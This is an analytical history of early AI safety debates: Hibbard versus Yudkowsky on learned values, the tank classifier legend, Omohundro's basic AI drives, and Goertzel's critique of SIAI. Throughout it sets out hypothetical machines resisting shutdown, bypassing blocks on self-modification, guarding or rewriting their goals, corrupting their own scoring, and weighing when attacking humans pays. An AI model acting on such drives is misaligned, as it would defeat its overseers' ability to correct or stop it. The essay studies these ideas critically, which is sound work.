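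Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, including that AI morality is an easy problem and that government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. Hibbard denied ever saying that safe AI was easy. He pointed out that governments already regulate nuclear reactors, which are not simple either.

In his reply, Hibbard also argued that regulators should inspect an AI's values. He described an AI as having values, learning by reinforcement how to satisfy them, and using a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. In his view, the learning and reasoning only need to be accurate, so safety depends on the values. He thought these could start out simple, as they do in a baby, who loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and connects those simple values to a rich understanding of her as its mind develops.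 He expected a machine that began with simple measures of human happiness to develop in the same way.

Yudkowsky thought reinforcement learning emerged from Bayesian reasoning (updating beliefs on evidence) and so was not fundamental. Hibbard answered that learning came before reasoning in the evolution of brains. Neither claim settles whether the baby comparison works. A baby has a human brain, which may be why warmth and milk lead to love and not just to skill at obtaining them.

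A list member named Durant wanted a machine that understood *why* its values were good, so that it could rebuild them if they became corrupted. He warned that people might otherwise face an invasion of tiny "bliss-bots" adjusting their brain chemistry. Hibbard replied that drugs bring only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn this. He added that "values can only be derived from other values", so a machine asked to judge its values needs some to judge them by. Loosemore's argument for compassion failed on this point two years later.

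Goertzel thought the main difference between the two sides was how fast they expected machines to improve. Hibbard agreed that speed mattered, but he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, which would give frightened voters time to demand regulation. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, and imagined a government project for safe AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If Yudkowsky was right that a single program might improve itself to superintelligence very quickly, most of these measures would come too late.

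In the same message, Hibbard responded to the objection that a machine devoted to human happiness could be no smarter than humans. "Values and intelligence are independent," he wrote. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Hibbard's claim also created a problem for his own position three years later.

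### The tank classifier

In *Two draft papers*, sent on 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) asked several mailing lists for corrections to two chapters he had written for Bostrom's book on global catastrophic risks. In one chapter, he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure, then told a story about the US Army.

In the story, researchers train a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections, to spot camouflaged tanks. They use 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network sorts these perfectly, along with another 100 that the researchers had kept back. But when the Pentagon tries it on its own photographs, the network does no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

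Nobody has found a first-hand report of this story. For *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collected versions dating back to 1992. They differ on the decade, the country and whose tanks were in the pictures. In Marvin Minsky's version, the clue was a difference in how somebody had developed two rolls of film, rather than the weather.

The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from an audience member. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he had heard a talk about a tank-detecting network about half a century earlier, and had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. Laveen Kanal and a colleague did work on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, and Gwern thinks the talk may have been theirs. But their method removed overall brightness from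 the images, and Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

The underlying problem is real, though usually milder than in the story. Gwern cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a program trained to recognize cars in one collection of photographs scored 57% on that collection and 36% on another. That is a serious drop, but the program had clearly learned something about cars.

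### "The AI is the code"

After the tank story, the chapter described a galaxy full of tiny molecular smiling faces. Hibbard objected the next day that he had never said anyone should use networks like the Army's, and that he had since changed his proposal. He was confident that the pictures would fool nobody because he predicted that by the time people could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human.

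Yudkowsky took this to mean that the superintelligence would know what its makers had meant. He replied that a tank classifier the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake if it had learned from the same photographs. Detecting clouds is foolish only compared with what the programmers wanted. Because the AI "*is* the code", as he put it, it has no separate standard for noticing the mistake.

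Hibbard's point was slightly different, and better than Yudkowsky allowed. He meant that builders who had an excellent recognizer could install it, not that the machine would correct its own values. But Yudkowsky was criticizing the plan as Hibbard had published it. Hibbard's 2001 column had said that "relatively simple machines" would do the learning, and in May 2003 he had said that current or near-future technology would be enough.

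In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a web page about the dispute, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a drawing from a face. Loosemore later built on this argument in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. But in his reply Hibbard also described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and that separation removes the contradiction. The part that plans can correctly identify a drawing while the part that gives out reward counts it as a smile. Hibbard himself had said that values and intelligence are independent, and in his design the recognizer supplies the values.

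### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky stated the problem best on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile. A computer can easily distinguish any two different images by comparing their pixels. The problem is whether the machine would sort the two kinds of smile as people want, with human smiles on one side and smiley faces on the other.

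Yudkowsky imagined training a machine on three smiles, marked as good examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. Later the machine encounters galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces. A rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that also accepts smiley faces both fit all fifteen training pictures, so the training does not favour either.

Even for a tiny picture, many rules can fit the same labels. A picture made of four black or white pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort those forms into "smile" and "not a smile". If a teacher labels ten of the forms, six remain, and 2^6 = 64 of the sortings still agree with every label. A black and white picture 256 pixels on a side can take 2^65,536 forms, so a teacher could never label more than a minute fraction of them. A learning program must therefore have some built-in preference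 among the rules that fit, which researchers call its *inductive bias*. With more computing power, the program can examine more rules, but it still cannot determine from the labels alone which one the teacher meant.

Hibbard answered on 15 June that people face the same difficulty and manage well enough. He argued that people agree about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if its training rewarded agreement. This was a reasonable reply, because a good learner may rarely pick a bad rule even when many bad rules fit the examples. People learn ordinary words from few examples because their biases suit the task, and a machine's biases might suit it too. Yudkowsky had shown that success would need an explanation, but he had not shown that failure was inevitable.

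In his August 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that some words are harder to learn than they look because their boundaries depend on what people value. His example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose life support was the subject of a public dispute. A machine trained on pictures of every living and dead person in ancient Greece still would not learn whether switching off her life support was murder. No ancient Greek was on life support, so the pictures would not reflect the considerations that people now bring to the question.

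The Schiavo example counts against Hibbard's appeal to consensus, because people disagreed about her case. It is less relevant to the smiley faces, because everybody agrees about those. Hibbard could include pictures of them in the training and mark them as bad. He would then have to do the same for very realistic sculptures of faces, which Yudkowsky also mentioned, and for whatever else a superintelligence might think of making.

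### A recognizer that is right 99.9% of the time

Yudkowsky argued that a recognizer will misjudge unfamiliar cases, and that a powerful machine rewarded by the recognizer will search for the cases the recognizer misjudges. He and Hibbard seldom separated these two claims. A recognizer can make many mistakes without much harm if nobody acts on them, as in the tank story, where the Pentagon returns the program.

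The claim about search needs very few mistakes. Suppose a recognizer is right about 99.9% of ordinary plans, and that its only errors are to overrate the rest. Suppose also that an overrated plan always scores higher than the best honest one. This is plausible for the smiley faces, since a molecular picture needs far less material than a contented person. A machine that considers some number of plans and carries out the one with the highest score will choose a bad plan whenever it has found one. If each plan has the same independent chance of being overrated, the results are as follows:

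| Plans considered | Chance of a bad choice, recognizer right 99.9% of the time | Chance of a bad choice, recognizer right 99.99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63.2% |

A tester who tries plans at random would find about one mistake in every thousand and might reasonably think the recognizer excellent, but a machine that searches ten thousand plans will almost certainly find a mistake and act on it. Making the recognizer ten times as accurate helps only until the machine can search ten times as many plans.

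Hibbard expected greater intelligence to make the system safer by improving the recognizer, but in this example it also improves the search, which makes the system more dangerous. The net effect depends on how quickly each part improves, and in Hibbard's 2001 design the recognizer is fixed while the planner keeps learning.

The example assumes that mistaken plans can score higher than sound ones. If they could not, searching would do little damage. A machine could also avoid plans unlike anything in its training, or ask people about them first. Hibbard proposed neither safeguard, but Yudkowsky's argument does not rule them out.

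### Letting people correct the definition

Hibbard had already moved away from a fixed recognizer. His 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, suggested two sets of learning processes. One learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and gets its reward when the people it currently recognizes agree with it. The other learns how to act in the world, and gets its reward when people are happy according to the first set. Hibbard wanted the machine to give much more weight to long-term happiness than to immediate pleasure, and more to unhappiness than to happiness, as a mother concentrates on the child who needs her most.

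In June 2006 Hibbard said he now repudiated hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to criticize the newer version. Yudkowsky saw no important difference, saying the machine could make tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny smiling faces. He offered a footnote about the 2004 paper but kept the 2001 quotation, because he wanted an example from a peer-reviewed AI journal and found the older paragraph clearer. Hibbard had some reason to feel badly treated, since the 2001 piece was a column in a graphics periodical and he had publicly given up the part in question.

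The newer design has an advantage that Yudkowsky did not address. The processes that learn from people's agreement do not control the machine's actions, so they cannot build speakers to agree with them. But the processes that do control its actions would benefit from a less strict recognizer. They could loosen its standards by surrounding it with agreeable voices, provided it classified the voices as human. The design has no independent check on that classification, because only people the recognizer already recognizes can correct it. If it classified a thousand speakers as people, their responses could outweigh those of a hundred real people on what counts as human.

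People could catch such errors while they still controlled the training, and continual correction is better than none. It would work less well on a machine that could choose who corrected it.

### Robin Lee Powell's question

To make the debate fairer, Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design with six features. The machine would recognize emotions as accurately as any person and keep relearning how. It would understand what makes each individual happy in the long run, and how people affect one another's happiness. The other three features dealt with the dead, population size and giving priority to the unhappy. Yudkowsky called these changes rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

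Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 member, answered that the design would fail at once, because the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the machine should aim at long-term life satisfaction. He said that people who have it are active, love someone, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation, and that nobody would describe a person with a permanently stimulated brain this way. Powell suggested that the machine could leave the "satisfaction centers" switched on instead.

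Hibbard then asked why a machine that understood people so well would treat them in a way Powell himself knew they would reject. Powell replied that he took people's stated wishes into account, while the machine's only goal was to make them happy.

Powell had found an implicit constraint that a machine would not learn just by getting better at recognizing happiness. Most people want a say in what happens to them and do not want to be overruled, even if they would be happier afterwards. Hibbard answered that the machine would take into account what people say, because it is an important part of how they express their emotions. But the machine would count a refusal only as a sign of unhappiness. If it expected a person to be unhappy for an hour and then satisfied for fifty years, giving more weight to the long term would make it more willing to ignore the refusal. Hibbard did say he was open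 to the machine needing motives besides human happiness.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky made a related point by supposing that Hibbard had managed to teach a machine exactly which facial expressions he would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work correctly. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire a person's face into a permanent smile and start copying the face. The machine would fail even though it recognized smiles perfectly and produced real smiles on real faces, because people wanted what normally causes a smile.

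Yudkowsky's wired-face example works against the 2001 column, which began with facial expressions. It is weaker against the position Hibbard held by 2006, because a person with a wired face is not active, loved and usefully employed. To refute that position, Yudkowsky would have needed an example of a life that passed every test of satisfaction and was still terrible. Powell's example, in which satisfaction is imposed on someone who has refused it, comes closer.

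### Two meanings of reinforcement learning

Much of the argument made no progress because the two men meant different things by "reinforcement learning". Yudkowsky meant the methods researchers were using, which he thought could not produce intelligence. Hibbard meant any process that learns from good and bad outcomes, including natural selection and the scientific method, so he felt that Yudkowsky was attacking an algorithm Hibbard had never recommended. Hibbard also said that if reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, a machine based on it would be no threat, and its friendliness would not matter.

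Both complaints were fair. Yudkowsky gave no general proof that rewarding a machine for human happiness must end badly, although Hibbard repeatedly asked for one. But Hibbard's definition of reinforcement was broad enough to include natural selection, and reinforcement in that sense need not make the learner care about what is rewarded. Natural selection favoured people who had children, yet people invented contraception, as Zero Powers had observed on the Extropians list. By Hibbard's definition, then, reinforcement had produced intelligent creatures without making them want what it rewarded.

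### Hibbard in 2012

Hibbard returned to the question in an exchange of letters with Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Singularity Institute. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence would be intelligent enough to learn human values. He compared this with language, where rules written by linguists had worked poorly and programs that learned from large amounts of text had done better.

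Muehlhauser accepted that such a machine could learn human values, but argued that "capability does not imply motivation". He thought getting the first superintelligence to learn them *and* act on them would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

This time Hibbard relied on human values as well as the machine's knowledge. He argued that nearly everybody thinks human extinction would be terrible, so a utility function that combined people's values in any reasonable way would rank it at or near the bottom. He concluded that a machine with that utility function would not kill people for their atoms, however useful the atoms were. Muehlhauser replied that some people think there are fates worse than death, and that programmers would still have to define "human". Hibbard softened his claim from "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal".

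His argument holds for a machine that already has such a utility function, but leaves open how to give a machine one. Hibbard was working on that problem with an agent design that did not depend on external rewards, and he acknowledged that he had no proof of a solution. He attributed his disagreement with Muehlhauser to different intuitions.

Muehlhauser said that avoiding extinction would not be enough, and gave the example of the robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* that keep people alive but lobotomize them. Hibbard thought Williamson had written the robots' orders to suit the plot. He said that nobody could call forced lobotomy serving or obeying people, and that a machine with an accurate model of human values would know that people value liberty.

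Hibbard worried more about politics, as he had in 2003. He most feared a machine that would understand human values accurately and use that knowledge to help its rich and powerful owners dominate everyone else.

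## Steve Omohundro's basic drives and how AGI engineers received them, 2007 to 2010

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about which goal to give a machine. Steve Omohundro thought nearly any goal would cause trouble, even one as harmless as playing chess. On 30 November 2007 he posted *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) on his company's website. In it he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would develop certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless something explicitly counteracted them.

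Omohundro soon put the argument to people who were trying to build such systems, at the first AGI conference, AGI-08, which Goertzel organized in Memphis in March 2008. Goertzel told the AGI list that he hoped to see many of its members there, and he sent SL4 the same announcement in April 2007. About 130 researchers came. Goertzel edited the proceedings with Pei Wang and Stan Franklin. The AGI-08 contents page lists Omohundro's paper under a workshop on the social and ethical implications of AGI, along with papers by Hibbard and Goertzel. Omohundro also sat on a panel about future research, which Goertzel chaired.

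Omohundro's workshop talk on 3 March lasted ten minutes. According to the revised transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he warned that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources, and behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He did not describe any program that had done these things. His argument came from economics and applied to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later classified his prediction as relying on philosophical argument and expert judgement.

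### Self-improvement and a clear utility function

When a machine improves its own program, the change helps with everything it does afterwards. Suppose a chess robot wins 60% of its games and could raise that to 70% by giving up 1,000 games to work on its algorithms. If it has time for 100,000 games, it wins 60,000 without the work and 69,300 with it. The work increases its total wins if it has time for more than 7,000 games.

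Omohundro expected machines to be careful about changing their own code, because a change that accidentally altered their goals would affect everything they did afterwards. They would therefore study themselves closely before changing anything. He considered two ways to stop them from changing their code, and thought both were hopeless. If designers blocked a machine's access to its code, it would treat the block as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against changing its code, it might build a separate agent to do the forbidden computation.

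Omohundro next argued that a self-improving machine would make its goals clear and consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles. If they pay $10 for each move, a round trip costs them $30 and leaves them where they started. A theorem that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann shows that an agent can lose resources in ways like this unless it behaves as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function.

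Competition in markets and in nature removes only the weaknesses that rivals are exploiting. Omohundro thought a self-improving machine would look for every possible weakness in itself and repair each one unless that took too many resources.

In 2003, Bostrom had claimed only that a machine with an explicit top goal would keep it. Omohundro responded to this limit by arguing that machines with messier motives would turn themselves into machines with an explicit top goal. But the theorem doesn't determine what the utility function contains, so the theorem-proving machine is equally consistent whether it gives people's objections a weight of 1 or 0.

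### Protecting the goal and its measurement

Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky before him, Omohundro argued that a machine has a reason to protect its goals. For example, an agent that loves books would resist a malicious arsonist who tried to give it the goal of burning them. He allowed three exceptions:

- The utility function may refer to itself. For example, a machine might score points for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. It does best by rewriting the function.
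- Storing the function may take a lot of memory. The machine might then delete parts it never expects to use.
- Changing the function may help in a conflict. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman, who wrote about catastrophic risks from AI.

Shulman's case is the most important in practice. Suppose a rival can steal goods worth 10 from a machine. If the machine retaliated, it would lose another 15 and the rival would lose 30. Retaliating after the theft would only add to the machine's losses, so the rival expects no retaliation and steals. If the machine visibly gives itself a desire for revenge, the rival expects to end up 20 worse off and leaves it alone, so the machine is better off by its original standards for having changed its goal.

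*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this to bargaining, promises and blackmail, and notes that other agents must be able to see at least part of the utility function. A machine that can change its goals to strike a deal might accept a change that people ask for, but it might also make itself vengeful.

A machine also has a reason to protect the measurement of its utility. Omohundro called false readings "counterfeit utility". A chess robot whose goal is to raise a count of wins in its memory can do that without playing, but a false count is useless to a robot whose goal is to win actual games. Bostrom had drawn the same distinction in 1997.

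A real program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, had a similar problem in the early 1980s. It invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one for its worth. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, quotes Lenat's account of a rule that quickly reached almost the maximum score of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually moved some of the code out of the program's reach. Eurisko shows that a program can corrupt its own scoring, but it is not an example of Omohundro's drive, because no part of it predicted the damage and tried to prevent it.

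### Staying switched on and getting resources

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro argues that a chess-playing robot has a reason to stay on because it can't play chess when it is switched off. He says that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends. By the same argument, the robot should copy itself if more copies would play more chess. The exceptions are what he calls "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, which he thinks don't matter for most real systems.

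The last drive is to acquire space, time, matter and usable energy, and to use them efficiently. In an earlier paper on self-improving AI, Omohundro (2007) had listed four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He expected the efficiency drive to lead to data compression and even to physical structures with every atom in place.

A machine has a drive to acquire resources because they help with almost any goal, but that does not explain why it would steal them. A chess robot could earn money and buy a faster computer. Omohundro argued that such a machine does not start out caring whom it hurts. In a later version of the example, the robot buys chess books and tutoring, then learns about banks and robs people at cash machines. It ignores the implicit constraint "do not rob anyone" because nobody put it in the goal.

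### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he used a similar phrase in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). He claimed that designers would have to do something to prevent advanced machines from stealing or resisting shutdown, not that every such machine would do these things. He still wanted people to build autonomous systems, and in 2016 he said he had seen no evidence that giving them good goals was extremely hard.

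Omohundro's examples show how counteracting a drive can fail. In one, a machine's goals include a revulsion against self-modification, but the revulsion covers only changes to its own code, so the machine gets around it by building another agent. Hibbard had the same worry about a super-intelligent lawyer.

Shutdown poses a different problem. Suppose the chess robot expects a score of 0.6 if it keeps playing, and its designers also give it a score for being switched off. It resists shutdown if that score is 0.5, but if the score is 0.7 it tries to get switched off, perhaps by frightening its owners. It is indifferent only at exactly 0.6, and that number changes whenever its expected score from playing does. A designer could try to keep the two scores equal, but would have to do so deliberately.

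### What the paper added to the list arguments

Nearly all of these drives had already come up on the lists or in documents that members discussed. Den Otter had argued in 2000 that any machine needs to survive. Yudkowsky's 2001 "convergent subgoals" included becoming more capable, and Bostrom's 1999 remark about atoms was an argument about resources. Ed Heflin had warned the AGI list in January 2003 that a machine could "game" the functions its makers used to evaluate it.

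Omohundro derived all the drives from one starting point, a system that acts to achieve a goal. His main new argument was that self-improvement leads to a consistent utility function. He also gave critics a paper in a conference volume to cite and attack, which Yudkowsky had found hard to get from other people in 2006.

Omohundro's view differs less from Yudkowsky's 2001 view than it appears to. Yudkowsky's reassurance about convergent subgoals applied to a machine that already had Friendliness as its supergoal, which in Omohundro's terms explicitly counteracts the drives. Omohundro was describing what happens without that counteraction.

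Omohundro's ideas resemble arguments made on the lists, but it is unclear whether he got any of them there. He knew several of the people involved. In the paper's acknowledgements he thanks Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Legg and Shulman, among others, for discussing the ideas, and in Memphis he said that Shulman's comments had led to additions. But in the talk he drew on von Neumann and later economists, and did not credit any of the drives to a list message.

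### Loosemore and Waser go through the drives

In 2008 Loosemore and another member, Mark Waser, discussed the drives one by one on the AGI list, though Loosemore ran out of time after the third. He thought Omohundro had assumed, without saying so, a "goal stack", a design that stores goals as explicit statements. His alternative was the separate motivational system he had described on SL4 in 2005.

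He accepted that a goal stack could handle "put the red pyramid on top of the green block". But he argued that a machine could interpret "improve thyself" in so many ways that nobody could say what it would do. In his own design, many urges and constraints would act at once, and self-improvement would be a mild tendency, as it is in most people.

Waser replied that the goal was vague only because Loosemore had left out what the improvement was for. A machine could aim, he said, to become better at achieving whatever goals it might have later. He agreed that the paper had a hidden assumption, but thought the assumption was that the machine *optimizes*, meaning it examines itself and tries to get better at what it does. Given that assumption, he said, the first drive was "basically a definition or a tautology".

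This concession matters more than Waser seems to have thought. If optimizers have the drive by definition, the open question is whether an AGI will be an optimizer. Omohundro's argument about consistency was meant to show that it would become one, but the argument starts with a machine that already looks for its own weaknesses and tries to remove them. Waser thought Loosemore's design was safer without a central optimizer, but that people would want to add one so the system could improve itself. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about what engineers would do and doesn't show that an AGI would become an optimizer by itself.

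Loosemore offered himself as a counterexample to goal preservation. He had no wish to change his sexual orientation, but he could imagine rewiring it as an experiment, knowing he would be happy with the result. Waser answered that this only showed the existing preference was weak and that curiosity could outweigh it. That seems right, and it resembles the case of the parent who regrets shouting. But it also means that a machine with many goals might give up some of them, so the drive protects the goals as a whole rather than each one.

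Omohundro remembers a much angrier reception than this. He wrote in 2016 that people at some of his early lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed things like "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Others told him that the drives applied only to evolved systems, only to emotional ones, or only to systems based on logic. The Memphis transcript contains no audience questions, so it is unclear whether anyone objected there. The complaint about economics at least raises Loosemore's fair question of whether an intelligent machine must behave like the rational agent in an economics textbook.

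### When would a machine rather cooperate?

In a 2008 paper, Waser disputed Omohundro's claim that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would probably "behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources". He argued that any intelligence with enough foresight would see that such behavior works only briefly before others retaliate. He cited humans as proof that intelligent beings can learn to cooperate.

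Joshua Fox and Shulman replied in 2010 by asking what happens if the machine is so powerful that people cannot threaten it. Yudkowsky had made the same point to Goertzel in 2003 with his story of the selfish AI.

By 2014 Waser was arguing that a diverse group of minds outperforms a single huge one, so sociability would *eventually* win even if nobody could threaten the machine. He admitted that a badly designed machine could be sociopathic for long enough to cause trouble. He also wrote that moral sense rather than rationality keeps people in check, and that a machine needs moral emotions it cannot modify. This gives up much of the 2008 claim, because good behaviour now depends on designers installing those emotions.

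In Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, the question is what an AI expects to gain from cooperating compared with attacking. Write C for the value of cooperation to the machine, S for a successful attack and F for a failed one. If p is the machine's estimate of its chance of success, attacking pays when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C, which means p > (C − F) / (S − F)

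Some invented values show how much the goal matters. In all three cases a failed attack is worth nothing.

| Machine | Value of cooperation | Value of success | Attack pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as many paperclips as possible, and people give it a small factory | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Same goal, but people reliably promise it a tenth of all resources | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
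| Wants only 10,000 paperclips, and will almost certainly get them | 0.99 | 1 | 99% |

For a world where nobody can make AI robustly safe, Shulman suggested building systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a machine gets by cooperating and what it gets by winning. On this account, the drive for resources does not automatically lead to violence, because a machine that doubts it would win may prefer to trade. But in the last row, a machine that is 99.9% sure of winning would still attack, because not attacking leaves a 1% risk of missing its paperclips. Modest goals therefore help most with machines that are not overwhelmingly powerful.

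### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

On 29 October 2010 Goertzel published an essay called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea was that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably not dangerous is "highly likely" to end the human race. Goertzel accepted that AGI might threaten human existence. He objected to "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for it, so he put one together himself:

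1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into caring little about them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the design was provably Friendly, the result would probably be a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

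Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the others. He thought human values were fairly robust because they had evolved and already took many forms. He thought an AGI would reach the level of a highly intelligent human gradually, and he expected no very fast takeoff before then. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, and still wanted to study early systems by experiment, as he had in 2003. He wrote that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

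The arithmetic supports him. If a fast takeoff has a 70% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 70% chance of producing a machine that disregards people, the chance of both is 49%. To reach 90%, each step would need a probability of about 95%. But this calculation covers only one route to disaster, and Omohundro's drives do not require a fast takeoff.

Goertzel also criticized the drives directly. He thought they depended on evolutionary ideas, and would hold for a population of AIs competing for resources but perhaps not for a network of partly merged minds. This misreads the argument. Omohundro mentioned natural selection only as one pressure towards rational behaviour, and he said explicitly that a self-improving machine would go beyond what competition forced on it. Even a chess robot with no competitors would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not play chess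 while off.

Robin Hanson responded on his blog in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. Like Goertzel, he doubted that an unnoticed machine in a basement would take over the world within a month. If one did, he thought a provably friendly design had only a remote chance of constraining it. But he thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures with values different from ours, and he expected economic growth to speed up suddenly as machines began to supply most intelligence. In that sense, he thought a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI was likely. He saw little point in trying to prevent it soon, because he thought a world government would be riskier. He also found it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours.

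Hanson agreed with SIAI that machines would probably end up with values different from ours, but he did not agree that this would be a catastrophe. His comparison with human descendants is reassuring only if the new minds leave room for people. Our ancestors' values changed over many generations while people kept having children, but a machine that used people's atoms for its goals would leave them no descendants.

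### SIAI's reply

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) had stated SIAI's own position, citing Omohundro and saying that the danger was indifference, not malice. This answers anyone who thinks the worry depends on machines hating people, but it does not give the probability Goertzel was asking for.

Goertzel later complained to Muehlhauser that SIAI kept talking about random minds when "nobody is advocating building a random mind." He planned to build a mind with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care. It would be more inclined than people are to choose its actions rationally according to its goals. Kaj Sotala, who did paid work for SIAI, called Goertzel's objection "a valid complaint" and drafted a reply, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*.

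Sotala argued that even Goertzel's carefully raised machine would very probably be unfriendly. Much of the draft extends Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard about smiles to all the concepts a machine would learn from people. Sotala added that people cannot fully define their own concepts and could not check the machine's by reading them directly. In his example, a machine that understood nearly everything correctly but had a different definition of "time" might still destroy humanity.

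In the draft, Sotala answers the complaint about random minds and gives reasons to expect some mismatch between human and machine concepts. One of the draft's premises is that a small mismatch would probably be catastrophic, and it needs at least as much support as the rest. One reader complained that Sotala had numbered the paragraphs of an informal discussion to make it look formal.

SIAI could have used Omohundro's paper to reply more directly. Omohundro derived the drives by assuming that a machine chooses its actions rationally according to its goals, which is how Goertzel wanted his machine to work. The drives would therefore apply to Goertzel's design too, however kindly he raised it, unless its goals gave enough weight to the people around it, as he hoped they would. The drives make a mistake in those goals more dangerous, but we can't infer from them how likely such a mistake is.

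Another reader, a software developer, raised a different objection to the random-mind argument. He said that most random programs crash, so the minds that work and can improve themselves are a very special group. He suggested that the simplest goal to protect such a mind from harm might also protect living things in general, and called this "Greenpeace by default". He admitted that this was baseless speculation, but thought the Scary Idea was no better. Someone replied that self-preservation helps with nearly any goal, while nothing comparable makes a machine preserve all life. The developer asked for three examples of such a goal, and the other commenter asked what the point would be.

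Another objection was that a machine told to make people happy would work out what its makers meant and do that. Sotala gave the answer Yudkowsky had given Hibbard, that the machine is its code, and added a comparison with hunger. People can learn why hunger evolved, but they still feel hungry when eating would not serve that purpose.

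## Whether a machine that understands an intention would follow it, 2007 to 2017

In his reply to Goertzel, Sotala assumed that a machine could understand what its makers meant and still do something else. Loosemore thought this was absurd for a machine of superhuman intelligence, and he spent years arguing about it with people who shared Yudkowsky's view. They developed their main answer from an essay Yudkowsky had written about wishes.

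### The mother in the burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a mindless device called an Outcome Pump. It contains a time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so its user only sees futures without a reset. The user can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. If that probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100.

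In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump does not take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body through the air, far from the centre.

The pump in effect multiplies each outcome's ordinary chance by its chance of escaping a reset, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

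| Outcome | Chance without the pump | Chance of no reset | Chance with the pump | Chance with the pump if explosions always cause a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 96.99% | 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| A firefighter carries her out | 1% | 1 in a million | 7.6% | 32.3% |
| She falls from a window | 2% | 1 in a million | 15.3% | 64.6% |
| An explosion throws her out | 0.01% | 1 in a thousand | 76.4% | 0% |

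The explosion starts as the least likely outcome and becomes the most likely, because it moves the mother farthest. Forbidding explosions makes both a rescue and a fatal fall more likely. In Yudkowsky's story, the user also forbids explosions, and the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

People seldom foresee such routes because they do not consider plans that would horrify them. Yudkowsky gave a real example from biology. Some early biologists thought that selection for small populations would lead animals to have fewer young. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, it produced cannibalism.

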